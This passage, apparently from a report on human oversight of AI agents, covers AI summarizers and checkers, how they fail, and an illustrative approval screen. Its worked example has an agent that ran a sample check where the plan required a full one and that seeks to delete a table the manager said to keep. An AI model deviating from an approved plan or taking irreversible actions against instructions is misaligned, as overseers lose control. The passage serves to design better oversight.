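Organizational measures seem to have even less evidence behind them than tools do. Researchers have at least tried new displays on people overseeing agents, whereas Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial of breaks, rotations or retraining for these people. Their one good argument for such measures is that breaks, audits and planted errors don't depend on the overseer's judgement at that moment, so they can still work when that judgement is poor, while a display can't help an overseer who has stopped reading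 it.

### When another AI summarizes or checks the work

A second AI's summaries can save the overseer a lot of reading, but the overseer then has to know when they are wrong. Sidecar's list of decisions and ParallelPilot's status lines are summaries of this kind.

Designers can make false statements easier to find. Sidecar links each item to its evidence, such as a piece of code, and waits for a minimum amount of evidence before listing the agent's decisions. An overseer can then check a few items at random. If three of a summary's 20 claims are false, checking five at random has about a 60% chance of finding at least one false claim. This method can't find omissions, because a missing fact has no link to follow. To find those, the overseer has to pick a few entries from the log and check whether the summary covers them.

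Ordinary software can produce some parts of a summary without a language model. For example, it can count how many records a program compared and display "1,000 of 40,000". An error in the program can make the count wrong, but the software can't report a check of a sample as "verified the copied data".

Adding a second AI as a checker can let more errors through if the manager stops reading the log. Suppose that 100 runs each contain one serious error, and that a manager who reads the log would catch 40 of them and a checking model would catch 30. Without the checker, 60 errors get through. With the checker, 42 get through (100 × 0.6 × 0.7) if the manager keeps reading as before and the two miss errors independently. If the manager stops reading, 70 get through.

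These numbers are invented, and a better checker would reverse the result. Anthropic's software for judging whether a user authorized an action missed 17% in an early test. A checker with the same miss rate would let only 17 errors through, even if the manager read nothing. But judging authorization is a different task from judging whether a summary is true. Zhu and Cai also list correlated failure, in which several agents go wrong together, among the drawbacks of combining agents.

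A checker that compared the two databases directly could detect that the old customer numbers are missing, even though every line of the log and the summary is true.

### An approval screen for the shop

The following screen is an illustration, and nobody has built or tested it. It puts the five facts that the manager needs next to the request "Delete the old customer table?":

| Line on the screen | Where software could get it |
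|---|---|
| You wrote: "Keep the old table until a full check has passed." | The manager's opening message, word for word |
| The plan said full check. The agent ran a sample. | The approved plan compared with the log of step 8 |
| Records compared: 1,000 of 40,000 | A count made by the checking program |
| Customers' old numbers exist only in this table. | A search of both databases |
| The undo procedure in step 11 needs this table. | A search of the agent's program files |

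The screen shows each fact where the manager will be looking when it matters, as the speed bugs do in Hutchins's cockpit. The first two lines make the conflict with the original instruction hard to miss. The last two state consequences instead of raw events, because a screen of plain facts did little to help people reason about consequences in the water-plant experiment.

Besides yes and no, the buttons could offer "Run the full check first" and "Save the old numbers and delete the table last," which would let the manager correct the plan without writing a reply. The screen could also show the five lines only after the manager answers a question about what they would lose if the table disappeared now. That might make the manager think, or just annoy them. It would make sense only for actions that can't be undone, because a manager who saw five lines before every web search would soon stop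 reading them.

Choosing the lines is the difficult part. A search for everything that mentions the old table would find the instruction and the undo procedure, but in a large company it might also find 200 harmless references, and a person or program would have to pick out the ones that matter. The search could also miss one. If the shop's accountant has a spreadsheet on her own laptop that reads the old table every month, no search of the agent's files would find it, and the manager might see a neat list of five facts and conclude that there was no sixth.
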